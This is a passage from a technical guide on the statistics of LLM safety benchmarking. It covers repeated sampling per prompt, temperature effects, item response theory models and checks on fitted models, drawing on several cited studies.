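Repetition alone can't explain why the models looked so much worse in the deep test. With the same prompts, settings and judge, extra responses reduce the noise but don't shift the average rate. Applying the shallow test's scoring rule to the deep test's labels would give Gemma a score of about 0.88 instead of 0.978, and GPT-OSS about 0.92 instead of 0.989. The shallow test had 270 responses per model, so sampling noise gives each score a standard error of less than 0.02. The gaps are about six standard errors for Gemma and four for GPT-OSS, so something else probably changed between the two tests, such as how the responses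 were scored.

Broadwater also found that fewer prompts had a perfect record in the deep test. Running each prompt more times would cause this by itself. A prompt with a 2% chance of an unsafe response has a 94% chance of no failures in three tries, but only a 13% chance in 100 tries.

Broadwater advises that estimates settle after about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. This is reasonable for an average over 90 prompts. If the average unsafe rate is 5%, 20 samples per prompt give 1,800 responses, and the standard error of the fixed-benchmark score is at most 0.5 percentage points. But for a single prompt with a 5% chance of an unsafe response, the standard error is still 3 points after 50 samples, which is too large to distinguish it from a prompt with a 2% chance.

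Broadwater predicts how often a model would fail in use by multiplying its failure rate by the number of queries, which gives about 19,500 failures per 100,000 queries for Gemma. This assumes that every query is like the benchmark's prompts. Most users don't send harmful requests, so the real number would be much lower.

### Recovering a scale of safety

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University repeated prompts for a different reason in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* They wanted to place models on a single safety scale using an item response model, which the next section explains. They tested 61 model configurations, each a model with a particular temperature and sampling setting, on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages.

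To decide how many times to run the prompts, the researchers simulated responses that depended on only one underlying factor, a model's overall safety. They then used principal component analysis, in which the first component is the pattern that explains the largest share of the variation in the data. With one pass through the prompts, the first component explained only 24% of the variance, because random variation in the single responses hid the factor. It explained 73% with 10 passes and more than 85% with 30. They chose 10 as a compromise between validity and cost, which required about 1.9 million responses, while 30 passes would have required almost 6 million.

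A simple formula, built like the variance formula from the pilot, gives nearly the same results. If the factor explains a share s of the variance with one pass, then with K passes it explains

s/(s + (1 − s)/K)

With s = 0.24, the formula gives 76% for 10 passes and 90% for 30. The simulation's results therefore depend mostly on how noisy the responses were with one pass. An evaluator whose models answer more consistently would start from a higher share and need fewer passes.

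One pass may still rank the models well despite the low share of explained variance. The 24% describes individual cells in the table, one for each model and prompt, while a model's safety level combines thousands of them. If a model has an unsafe rate of 5%, one pass through 3,150 prompts gives the fixed-benchmark score a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points. Ten passes are more useful for estimates about single prompts, such as how much harder or easier a prompt was in a given language than the researchers' statistical model would predict. Even these estimates were fairly stable from pass to pass, with an average correlation of 0.89.

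The researchers also tested 53 of the configurations on XSafety, another multilingual benchmark, running each prompt once. On the first benchmark, the strongest pattern in the responses explained 7.4 times as much variance as the second strongest. On XSafety the ratio was 3.3, which they called borderline because they required a ratio above 3 to justify a single scale. The single pass may partly explain the lower ratio, because noise reduces it even when a single scale fits well.

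### What the same number of samples achieves

The table compares these purposes using the formulas above. It uses odd numbers of samples so that majority votes can't tie.

| Samples per prompt (K) | Majority label wrong, for a prompt that is unsafe 20% of the time | At least one failure seen, for a prompt that is unsafe 5% of the time | Variance explained by the shared factor, if it explains 24% with one sample |
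|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 24% |
| 3 | 10% | 14% | 49% |
| 5 | 6% | 23% | 61% |
| 11 | 1% | 43% | 78% |
| 21 | 0.1% | 66% | 87% |
| 59 | Under 0.1% | 95% | 95% |

Eleven samples are plenty for a majority label on this kind of prompt, but more often than not they will include no example of a failure that occurs 5% of the time. Assigning a majority label and detecting rare failures can also conflict. As K grows, a prompt that is unsafe 20% of the time becomes almost certain to be labeled "safe" and almost certain to produce at least one harmful answer.

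The right number of repeats also varies between models and languages. Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that responses were less consistent in languages with little training data, such as Swahili and Javanese, than in English. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of data-science tasks, ran three models ten times on each of 45 tasks. For GPT-6 Astra, the share of tasks solved at least once in several attempts was close to the share solved every time, so repeating a task hardly changed the result. For two open models, GLM 5.3 and Qwen 3.6 35B, the two shares differed widely after five attempts. These tasks didn't test safety, but the results are another reason to choose K from a pilot on the same models.

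### What a single response at temperature zero measures

Larsen considers one sample per prompt enough at temperature 0, based on a test of Llama 3.1 8B. A single response matched the majority of five 98.7% of the time at temperature 0, 95.1% at 0.3, 92.8% at 0.7 and 90.3% at 1.

That one sample doesn't show how often users would get a different response at a higher temperature. In the earlier example, where a refusal has a score of 2 and a helpful answer a score of 1, the model always refuses at temperature 0. If someone asks ten times, the chance of getting at least one helpful answer is 30% at temperature 0.3 and 96% at temperature 1. A test only at temperature 0 would give this model the same perfect result as a model with scores of 20 and 1. Nguyen and colleagues suggest using temperature 0 as a control, not as the only test, when the deployed model samples its responses.

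A higher temperature doesn't always make a model less safe. Larsen found the lowest rate of full compliance, 3.0%, at temperature 1, possibly because the text became less coherent. In Broadwater's deep test, GPT-OSS's failure rate fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8, while the other three models' rates hardly changed. Because the effect differs between models, an evaluator can't use a result at temperature 0 to work out the result at another temperature.

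The effect on rankings may still be small. The Stanford study's 61 configurations came from 16 models, most tested at four temperatures from 0.4 to 1.3. A model's unsafe rate varied by 0.3 to 2.5 points across its settings. When Zhang, Patel and colleagues refitted their statistical model with only one setting per language model, no language model moved by more than one place. They didn't test temperature 0, so a ranking at temperature 0 might not match one at 0.7.

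Larsen's majority label combines 20 responses sampled at four temperatures, so analysing each temperature separately is better. The most useful temperature to test is the one at which people will use the model. If users can change it, as they often can through an API, the evaluator should test several and report the results for each.

Rounding differences are one likely reason that responses vary at temperature 0 when an evaluator tests a model on its provider's servers, and *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) lists two others. Some models send each token to only a few of their specialised sub-networks, and the choice can depend on other users' requests in the same batch. Providers may also move requests between different generations of hardware. Customers can't see any of this, so an evaluator who plans to use one response per prompt at temperature 0 should first repeat some of the prompts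 on different days to check how often the labels change.

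## Fitting an item response model to repeated responses

Comparing two models by their average rate of safe responses is fair only if both answered the same prompts. If one developer reports that model A responds safely 84% of the time, and another reports 69% for model B on a different set of prompts, B may still be the safer model because its prompts may have been harder. The same problem arises when a benchmark replaces some of its prompts each year, or when some of a model's responses are missing. Item response theory addresses this by estimating how safe each model is and how difficult each prompt is from the same data.

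### A safety level for each model and a difficulty for each prompt

The one-parameter model (1PL), also called the Rasch model, gives each language model a safety level θ and each prompt a difficulty b:

P(safe) = logistic(θ − b)

The logistic function turns any number x into a probability, 1/(1 + exp(−x)). It gives 50% when x is 0, 73% when x is 1 and 95% when x is 3. A model whose safety level equals a prompt's difficulty therefore responds safely half the time. This is the same equation as in the pilot's logistic mixed model, with the signs reversed because this one predicts safe responses.

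Suppose model A has a safety level of 1 and model B has 2. Their chances of a safe response to three prompts are:

| Prompt | Difficulty (b) | Model A (θ = 1) | Model B (θ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | −2 | 95% | 98% |
| Medium | 0 | 73% | 88% |
| Hard | 2 | 27% | 50% |

B is safer than A on every prompt, but if A answers only the easy and medium prompts and B answers only the medium and hard ones, A averages 84% and B averages 69%.

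We can compare A and B because both tests include the medium prompt. On that prompt, the log-odds of a safe response are 1 for A and 2 for B. The prompt's difficulty cancels when we subtract, so B's safety level is 1 higher than A's. B responds safely to the hard prompt half the time, so that prompt's difficulty equals B's safety level. We can then predict that A, which never saw the hard prompt, would respond safely to it 27% of the time. Averaged over all three prompts, the predicted unsafe rates are 35% for A and 21% for B. An evaluator can publish these rates instead of θ, which means little to most readers.

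Without the shared prompt, any difference between A's and B's safety levels would fit the data equally well, unless other models had answered some of A's prompts and some of B's.

When every model answers every prompt the same number of times, the 1PL ranks the models in the same order as their average unsafe rates, because its estimate of θ depends only on a model's total number of safe responses. The 1PL is therefore more useful when the data are incomplete.

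### Prompts that separate models more sharply than others

The two-parameter model (2PL) adds a discrimination a for each prompt:

P(safe) = logistic(a(θ − b))

A larger discrimination a makes the chance of a safe response rise more steeply around the prompt's difficulty. Suppose a is 0.5 for the medium prompt and 2 for the hard prompt. On the medium prompt, the chances become 62% for A and 73% for B, and the gap shrinks from 15 points to 11. On the hard prompt, the chances become 12% for A and 50% for B, and the gap grows from 23 points to 38.

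*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses the 2PL because safety prompts differ widely in how sharply they separate models. Zhang, Patel and colleagues, whose multilingual study the previous section described, found discriminations from 0.27 to 8.11. The 2PL fitted their data better than the 1PL, even after a penalty for its 315 extra parameters, one per prompt. But the safety levels from the two versions correlated at 0.977, so the choice had little effect on the ranking.

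In the 2PL, θ depends on a count of a model's safe responses, each weighted by its prompt's discrimination. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, plotted the estimated abilities of thousands of models against their average scores on a set of politics questions. Models derived from Mistral, an open model, mostly formed their own band. Weighting the average by discrimination, as the 2PL requires, nearly merged the bands.

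This weighting does not account for the severity of harms. In the example, a safe response to the hard prompt counts four times as much as one to the medium prompt because the hard prompt separates models better, even though the medium prompt might be about chemical weapons and the hard one about insults. An evaluator who cares more about some harms than others has to report those categories separately or weight the predicted unsafe rates by severity.

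Item response models for knowledge tests sometimes include a third parameter, a minimum chance of success that allows for lucky guesses. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) fitted this version to mathematics and general knowledge questions. The parameter is of little use for open-ended harmful requests, which have no equivalent of a lucky guess.

### When to keep severity scores

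Many judges score responses on a severity scale, and a safe-or-unsafe label hides the difference between a vague hint and full instructions. A graded response model keeps the whole scale by giving each prompt several thresholds instead of one difficulty. With three possible labels (full compliance, partial answer and refusal), a prompt has two thresholds:

P(partial answer or refusal) = logistic(a(θ − b₁))

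P(refusal) = logistic(a(θ − b₂))

The chance of a partial answer is the difference between the two. If a is 1 and the thresholds are −1 and 1, model A refuses 50% of the time, gives a partial answer 38% of the time and complies fully 12% of the time. The figures for model B are 73%, 22% and 5%.

The graded version helps when intermediate labels are common, as in Larsen's example, and the judge assigns them consistently. In the multilingual study, GPT-5.2 scored responses from 1 (full violation) to 5 (safe refusal) and rarely used the middle of the scale. Safety levels from the graded model correlated at 0.952 with those from the 1PL. The judge also agreed less with the two human labellers on the full scale (kappa of 0.69 and 0.75) than on whether a response was safe or unsafe (0.80 and 0.83). Kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1. Zhang, Patel and colleagues therefore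 counted scores of 4 and 5 as safe and 1 to 3 as unsafe, and used the 2PL.

### From one response to K responses

Fitting an item response model means finding the values of θ, a and b that make the observed labels most probable. A single response has probability P if it is safe and 1 − P if it is not. If y of K responses are safe, the probability of that count comes from the binomial distribution:

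(number of ways to choose y of K) × P^y × (1 − P)^(K − y)

The first factor doesn't depend on the parameters, so it doesn't affect the fit. Each model-prompt pair adds y log P + (K − y) log(1 − P) to the log-likelihood, and the software looks for the parameters that maximize it. A pair with 7 safe responses out of 10 adds the most when P is 70%. Entering the ten labels one by one gives the same result, but entering only the majority label loses information about how often the model fails.

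*Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the K responses into a rate and treats it as a draw from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. In the paper's simulations, the method estimated question difficulties reliably with as few as two models, while single yes-or-no responses required 30 to 60 times as many models. But the simulated rates had errors with a standard deviation of only 0.01. When P is 50%, that precision takes 2,500 responses per prompt, and with 10 responses the standard deviation is 0.16. The beta distribution also needs an adjustment for rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are very common in safety tests. The binomial doesn't need one, so it is the better choice for most safety benchmarks.

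### How much information the responses carry

Fisher information measures how precisely the responses determine θ. If the K responses to a prompt are independent, the prompt contributes

K × a² × P(1 − P)

Total information is the sum of each prompt's information, and the standard error of θ is one over the square root of that total. With one response to each of 100 prompts, a discrimination of 1 and P at 50%, the total is 25 and the standard error is 0.20. At P = 50%, a difference of 0.20 in θ changes the safe rate by 5 points, which is also the standard error of a 50% rate on 100 prompts.

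A prompt provides the most information when its difficulty is close to the model's safety level. As the probability of a safe response, P, rises from 50% to 95%, P(1 − P) falls from 0.25 to 0.0475 and the standard error of θ rises from 0.20 to 0.46. Information is proportional to the square of discrimination, so doubling discrimination while P stays the same halves the standard error.

The formula treats a and b as known. Takayama and Shimizu call the result a fixed-item standard error, because it leaves out the uncertainty in the prompts' parameters.

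### Why ten repeats are not ten independent observations

According to the formula, ten responses per prompt provide ten times as much information about θ as one. This is true only if the responses are independent given θ, a and b, an assumption called local independence. Repeated responses usually violate it because a model can do consistently better or worse on a particular prompt than its safety level predicts. This prompt-by-model interaction shifts all ten responses in the same direction.

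Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, found very large model–item interactions in the scores of 1,348 models on 5,761 reasoning questions. In one task, the answer was "Yes" for 122 questions and "No" for 128. One model got all the "Yes" questions right and all the "No" questions wrong, and another did the reverse. Both were right about half the time, so their average scores would be nearly equal.

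Two other models had totals only 14 questions apart, but on 2,158 questions exactly one of them was right. Each model had only one recorded result per question, so chance could explain some of these disagreements. To estimate the lasting differences, Luo and colleagues placed the models and questions on a two-dimensional map and lowered a model's chance of success on questions further away from it. In a separate analysis of 100 models, adding this map improved predictions of held-out responses in all ten trials. They also estimated how much each model's score depended on which answer was correct. Removing that part moved one of the two models from 396th place to 814th and the other from 344th to 97th. These weren't safety tests, but two models with similar safety scores can also differ in this way if one is weak on role-play prompts and the other on medical ones.

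We can include the interaction in the equation as an extra term u, which differs for each pair of a model and a prompt but stays the same across repeats:

log-odds of a safe response = a(θ − b) + u

Suppose an evaluation has 100 prompts with a = 1 and P = 50%, and the variance of u is 1. On about two-thirds of the prompts, the model's real chance of a safe response is then between 27% and 73%, although θ and b predict 50% for all of them. Near 50%, the logistic curve is almost a straight line, so each prompt gives an approximate estimate of θ with two sources of error. Chance in the responses has a variance of 1/(K × 0.25), or 4/K, and the interaction has a variance of 1 whatever K is. Averaging over the prompts gives

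standard error of θ = √((1 + 4/K)/100)

| Samples per prompt (K) | Standard error if repeats were independent | Standard error with the interaction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.10 |

With ten samples per prompt, the Fisher formula gives a standard error about half as large as it should be. If two models were equally safe, a test using that standard error would find a significant difference about 30% of the time instead of 5%. Getting the true standard error below 0.10 requires more prompts, no matter how many times each one is repeated.

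This is the pilot's formula, √((ω² + σ²/K)/n), on the log-odds scale. The smaller figure, 0.06, is roughly how much θ would vary if the evaluator reran the same 100 prompts, like the standard error of a fixed-benchmark score. The larger figure applies if the evaluator uses other prompts of the same kind.

The interaction also affects the prompts' estimated difficulties. In the binomial likelihood, a model with ten responses per prompt counts ten times as much as a model with one, but under the assumptions of the example, the ten responses provide only about 3.6 times as much information about a prompt's difficulty. An evaluator who combines data from several sources should avoid very unequal numbers of repeats or include the interaction in the fit.

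The direct remedy is to fit u as a random effect, as in the pilot's mixed model. Another is to keep the simple equation and calculate standard errors that allow for dependence. Takayama and Shimizu do this for θ by treating all responses to a prompt as one cluster. Their standard errors closely matched the real errors in simulated data, but the simulated repeats were independent, so the test doesn't show how well the method works when the interaction is large. An evaluator can also use a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts and refits the 2PL each time.

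Some of the interaction may come from a prompt's wording. Jo and Wilson prove that a test with one fixed wording per question cannot separate a model's ability from its reaction to the wording, because raising one and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the predicted responses unchanged. Rewording the prompt for each repeat reduces this part of the error. If wording caused half of the interaction variance in the example, ten wordings with one response each would give a standard error of 0.097, compared with 0.118 for ten repeats of one wording.

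### Separating hard prompts from hard languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues extended the 2PL to explain why models fail more often in some languages than in others, and fitted it to their 1.9 million responses from 61 configurations in ten languages. Their equation, called a multi-group model, splits both the model's side and the prompt's side by language:

P(safe) = logistic(a × (model's side − prompt's side))

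model's side = safety level + the model's adjustment for the language

prompt's side = prompt hardness + language difficulty + prompt-specific language gap

English is the reference language, so the adjustment, the language difficulty and the gap are all zero for English. The gap measures how much harder a prompt is in a given language than we would predict from its difficulty in English and the language's general difficulty.

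Suppose a model has a safety level of 1.5 and a prompt has a hardness of −1 and a discrimination of 2. In English, the chance of a safe response is logistic(2 × 2.5), or 99.3%. In Swahili, the model's adjustment is −0.3, the language difficulty is 0.3 and the gap for this prompt is 0.9, so the chance falls to logistic(2 × 1), or 88%. The prompt's gap accounts for 0.9 of the total change of 1.5 on the safety scale, so the evaluator should check the prompt's translation before attributing the drop to the model.

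Raising the difficulty of Swahili by 0.5 and lowering every prompt's Swahili gap by 0.5 leaves the predicted responses unchanged, so the responses alone can't determine the split between the two. To fix the split, the researchers chose 40 anchors, which are prompts that behave much the same in every language. They excluded prompts with safe rates below 5% or above 95%, then chose those whose fitted curves differed least between English and the other languages. They assumed that the anchors' gaps were very close to zero.

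For the other 275 prompts they used a horseshoe prior, which pulls most gaps towards zero but leaves the few large ones almost unchanged. When they chose anchors by a traditional method, the correlation between a language's difficulty and its average gap was 0.94, so the two were almost impossible to tell apart. With their own anchors and the horseshoe prior, the correlation was 0.08.

Zhang, Patel and colleagues also tested the choice of anchors on simulated data in which they knew which prompts had gaps. When a quarter of the prompts had gaps like those in the real data, 9% of the chosen anchors had gaps, compared with 25% under random choice. When half the prompts had gaps in the same direction, 60% of the chosen anchors had gaps, which was worse than random choice. Even with anchors, the predictions wouldn't change if every model's adjustment for Swahili and the difficulty of Swahili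 both rose by 0.5. Only the priors on these quantities can separate them, so an evaluator shouldn't read much into the difficulty of a language on its own.

The gaps helped find faulty prompts. The largest gaps came from a request for help hot-wiring a car, which was mistranslated into Bengali as a question about warming up a car. Native speakers found six severe mistranslations among the prompts with the largest gaps, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in the gaps.

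### How well the multi-group model predicts new responses

The researchers tested the fitted model by holding out some of the data and predicting it from the rest. They scored the predictions by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the same measure as for the judges, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They compared the fitted model with a lookup table that predicts each response from the average safe rate for the same prompt in the same language.

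| Held-out data | Multi-group model | Multi-group model without the gap | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random 20% of responses | 0.939 | 0.887 | 0.894 |
| All responses in one language | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| All responses from one model family | 0.834 | 0.807 | 0.863 |

These are averages over several rounds. Pooling the random rounds gave an AUC of 0.940. The gap improved predictions when the data included other responses to the same prompt in the same language, but it couldn't help with a language missing from the data.

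The lookup table scored 0.500 in the second test because it had no data for the missing language. Each model's average safe rate is a fairer comparison, and it scored 0.701, so the multi-group model still did much better. In the third test, the lookup table did better because it could still use other families' responses, while the fit had no data on how safe the new family's models were. An item response model therefore can't rank a new model until that model has answered some prompts.

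The safety level in this equation is the level in English, which affects the ranking. 43% of the configurations moved by at least ten places between the ranking by safety level and the ranking by unsafe rate over all languages. Much of this movement may come from defining the safety level in English, since 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in that language. When the researchers refitted the equation with other reference languages, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.88. For an overall ranking, averaging each model's predicted unsafe rates over the languages that matter to its users is better.

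The equation has no term for a particular model's weakness on a particular prompt, because the gap is the same for every model. The ten repeats therefore aren't ten independent measurements of θ, and standard errors that treat them as independent would be too small. The researchers checked local independence by looking for correlations between different prompts, which can't reveal dependence between repeats of the same prompt.

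### Fitting the model to a benchmark

The fit uses a response matrix with a row for each model and a column for each prompt. Each cell holds the number of safe responses and the number of valid ones. A higher count has to mean better behaviour on every prompt, so Fonseca Rivera and colleagues assign 1 to the response the benchmark rewards, which is a refusal for a harmful request and an answer for a harmless one. Models that do well on harmful requests often do badly on harmless ones, so the two kinds of prompt need separate scales.

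An item response model can be fitted even when some cells are missing. A cell with no valid responses adds nothing to the likelihood, and the software estimates θ from the language model's other cells. Some other methods require complete data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only 134 of 169 models to analyze how the benchmarks relate to each other, because the judge had failed on at least one response from each of the other 35.

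Leaving cells out is reasonable only if the missing responses resemble the rest. Zhang, Patel and colleagues made this assumption for the 0.7% of responses that were invalid. If a provider's filter blocks the most harmful responses or a judge refuses to read them, the missing responses are probably less safe than the others. An evaluator can fit the 2PL twice, once counting every missing response as safe and once counting them all as unsafe, and compare the rankings.

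There are three common ways to estimate the parameters:

- Joint estimation finds the best value for every model and prompt. Takayama and Shimizu update the abilities while holding the questions' parameters fixed, then do the reverse, and repeat until the values settle. The values they settle on may not be the best ones, so an evaluator should repeat the fit from several starting points.
- Marginal maximum likelihood treats the safety levels as draws from a distribution and averages over it while estimating the prompts' parameters. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026), which applied item response theory to grading criteria, used 61 possible levels between −4 and 4.
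- Bayesian estimation by random sampling, as in HiBayES, is slow with thousands of prompts, so Zhang, Patel and colleagues used variational inference, which approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution. It is much faster but tends to understate the uncertainty.

The choice of fitting method may matter little for predicting held-out responses. *The Masked Advantage* (2026), a study of cultural knowledge, found that maximum likelihood did as well as a sampling method or slightly better, with much less computation.

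Maximum likelihood gives no finite difficulty estimate for a prompt that every model handles safely, because a lower difficulty always fits slightly better. Likewise, it gives no finite safety estimate for a model with no unsafe responses. A prior on the parameters keeps these estimates finite but largely determines them. The estimates for every prompt also depend on how many models answered it. Repeated responses give more precise data on each model but don't add models, so fits with few models can still be unstable.

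The evaluator also has to fix the scale. Adding 5 to every safety level and every difficulty leaves all the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling θ and b while halving a. Evaluators commonly set the mean of the safety levels to 0 and their standard deviation to 1. A model at θ = 1 is then one standard deviation safer than the average model in the fit, and its θ would change if the evaluator added several unsafe models to the group. Some programs, and Takayama and Shimizu's equation, multiply a by 1.702, so a discrimination of 1 there equals 1.702 in the equations used here.

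Each separate fit has its own scale. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* fitted 53 response matrices independently, so a model's ability in one can't be compared directly with its ability in another. To add a new model to an existing scale, an evaluator can hold the prompts' estimated difficulties and discriminations fixed and estimate only the new model's θ.

This works only if the evaluator tests the new model the same way as the old ones. Takayama and Shimizu combined two leaderboards that used the same questions. One recorded the probability a model gave the correct option, and the other recorded whether its answer was right. For the 22 models on both, ability estimates were generally higher when based on the right-or-wrong scores. A safety evaluator would risk a similar shift by combining results from different judges, temperatures or labelling rules on one scale.

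## Checking whether the fitted item response model can be trusted

Item response theory was developed for human tests, where thousands of people may answer a few dozen questions. Safety benchmarks instead have thousands of prompts and at most a few hundred models. The software still estimates a difficulty and a discrimination for every prompt, but some of those estimates may be mostly noise. Before using a fit, an evaluator should refit it on half the models, try the method on simulated data, check whether one scale is enough, look for patterns the fit misses, and predict the responses of models that were left out.

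### Few models and thousands of prompts

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected responses from 192 chat models on eight benchmarks with 5,255 prompts. Each model answered each prompt once at temperature 0, and each benchmark's prescribed judge scored the responses. The researchers dropped 188 prompts that had no valid responses or got the same label from every model, then fitted a separate 2PL to each benchmark. Each of the remaining 5,067 prompts has a difficulty and a discrimination, both estimated from at most 192 yes-or-no labels. If 95% of the models handle a prompt safely, fewer than ten labels are unsafe, and the prompt's estimated discrimination depends on which models those came from.

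Many of the models are also closely related. Alibaba's Qwen family accounts for 36 of the 192, and some entries are differently dated versions of the same model. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) found that 1,000 entries on a public leaderboard included only 869 distinct models, which came from 50 combinations of model family and size. Related models tend to fail on the same prompts, so 1,000 entries provide much less evidence than 1,000 independent models would.

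### A prompt that splits the models perfectly

Suppose four models have safety levels of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. A prompt gets unsafe responses from the two less safe models and safe responses from the other two. If the prompt's difficulty is 0, the 2PL gives this pattern a probability of 26% when the discrimination is 1, 85% when it is 5 and 99.99% when it is 20. Raising the discrimination always makes this pattern more likely, so its maximum likelihood estimate goes to infinity.

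A prompt with a true discrimination of only 1 would produce this pattern by chance 26% of the time. It would separate the four models perfectly at some point on the scale 57% of the time. Perfect splits become rarer with more models, but some are still likely in a benchmark with thousands of prompts. Repeated responses also make them rarer. If each of the four models answered ten times and the repeats were independent, all 40 responses would follow the split less than once in 700,000 tries.

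The usual remedy is regularisation, which adds a prior to the fit so that extreme estimates need strong evidence. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a log-normal prior, which assumes the logarithm of each discrimination is drawn from a normal distribution. In the four-model example, the estimate depends mostly on the prior because there is so little evidence. A log-normal prior centred on 1 gives an estimate of about 1.3 if the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, and about 2.2 if the standard deviation is 1.

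A log-normal prior also rules out negative discriminations. If safer models do worse on a prompt than less safe ones, perhaps because someone reversed its scoring, the fit gives that prompt a discrimination near zero. An evaluator can find such prompts before fitting by correlating the labels on each prompt with the models' average safe rates on the other prompts.

### Refitting on half the models

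To test their priors, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues divided the models into two random halves and fitted the 2PL to each. They took the 25 prompts with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other. Averaged over ten random splits, the results were:

| Benchmark | Discrimination kept without priors | Discrimination kept with priors |
|---|---|---|
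| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

Some loss of discrimination is inevitable, because choosing the prompts with the highest estimates favours those overestimated by chance. This loss still matters when the model uses priors. Fisher information depends on the square of the discrimination, so prompts that keep 68% of their estimated discrimination provide only about 46% of the expected information. Standard errors calculated from the original estimates would be about a third too small. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* found that short tests save the most when discrimination varies widely between prompts, so overestimated discrimination can also make a short test look better than it is.

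A fit to all the models should be more stable than a fit to half of them. But a random split puts closely related models in both halves, which makes the two fits agree more than fits to independent groups of models would. Keeping each model family in one half makes the test stricter.

Difficulty is easier to estimate than discrimination. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* fitted an item response model separately to two random groups of 500 language models, and the two sets of difficulty estimates for 14,042 questions had a correlation of 0.992. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) used only 12 language models, chosen to cover the whole range of ability, with up to 32 responses to each question. Its tests suggested that this was enough to estimate difficulty stably. They don't show that 12 models are enough to estimate discrimination. An unusual weakness in one of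 the 12 would also affect all of its responses to a question.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* used 102 language models to compare estimates of difficulty and discrimination across 11 translations of 250 mathematics questions. It measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 when every language ranks the questions identically and averages about 0.09 when the rankings are unrelated. For the 2PL, W was 0.53 for difficulty and 0.19 for discrimination. Within each language, two halves of the models gave similar estimates, so most of the disagreement between languages probably came from the translations.

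Unstable discriminations can change a ranking, because the 2PL weights each safe response by its prompt's discrimination. An evaluator can avoid this by using the 1PL, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that its assumption of equal discriminations failed on all eight benchmarks. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) nevertheless preferred the 1PL on seven of the eight, which the researchers attribute to its heavy penalty on extra parameters. Both results would make sense if discriminations differ but about 170 models are too few to estimate each one well. A 2PL with priors is a reasonable compromise, and if every model has answered every prompt, an evaluator should also check that the ranking is similar to the one by average unsafe rate.

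### Trying the method on simulated data

In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated responses using question parameters and ability distributions from six language model benchmarks. They estimated the parameters with marginal maximum likelihood, Bayesian sampling, variational inference and a neural network, and compared the four methods under three item response models, in 18,000 conditions.

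Classical methods may become impractical on large benchmarks, and the methods that scale may give unreliable question parameters and rankings when there are few models or when the models' abilities don't follow a normal distribution. Jiang and colleagues note that abilities on AI benchmarks may be skewed or fall into clusters. If a prompt's difficulty lies between two clusters, no models are near it, so we can tell from the data that the chance of a safe response rises somewhere in the gap, but not where or how steeply. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) uses a more flexible version of the 2PL that allows for skewed or clustered abilities.

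The multilingual study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues at Stanford, which used variational inference, had both problems. It covered only 16 language models, and eight non-reasoning configurations of xAI's Grok formed a much less safe group, with an average safety level of −0.36 compared with 0.92 across all configurations. The ranking was stable when they refitted with one configuration per model, but that doesn't show whether the prompts' parameters are accurate.

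The estimates also need measures of uncertainty. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) criticises earlier work that used a neural estimator for evaluating only point estimates, and adds an approximate posterior. Uncertainty matters most for prompts on which nearly all models get the same label, such as one that only two of 60 models fail.

An evaluator can test a method on data like their own with a parameter recovery study, which *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) used to check a 1PL of how well language models grade students' answers:

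1. Fit the item response model to the real data.
2. Use the fitted values to calculate the probability of a safe response for every model and prompt, and draw a new set of labels from those probabilities.
3. Refit the model to the simulated labels in the same way.
4. Put the new estimates on the original scale and compare them with the values that generated the data.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 many times shows how far off the estimates can be by chance. For a ranking, the evaluator should also count how often two neighbouring models swap places. This test is optimistic because the simulated data follow the fitted equation exactly. Adding a prompt-by-model interaction to step 2 makes it more realistic.

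### One safety scale or several

A single ranking by safety level makes sense only if one scale explains most of the differences between models. Factor analysis tests this by looking for a few hidden scales, called factors, that could explain the correlations between many measurements. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to the safety levels of 134 models on their eight benchmarks. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three:

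| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks score responses |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity measure and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | A search for fixed phrases |

The number of scales is uncertain, but the researchers consider it well established that there are at least two. When they fitted item response models with one to four scales directly to the responses, the model with two had the best BIC. Predictions for held-out language models improved a great deal with a second scale, about half as much with a third and only slightly with a fourth.

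The names of the factors are also uncertain. Like HarmBench, AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer contain harmful requests that a model should refuse, but neither belongs to the same factor as HarmBench. As the table shows, the factors line up with the scoring methods, so some of what they measure may be differences between judges. Scoring methods can't easily explain why OR-Bench-Hard runs opposite to HarmBench, though, because language models score both. Scoring all the responses with one judge and repeating the analysis would show how much of the pattern comes from the judges. The TruthfulQA labels were also unstable. When the researchers collected responses again from the same models, a median of 25% of the labels changed, compared with 2.8% on Do-Not-Answer.

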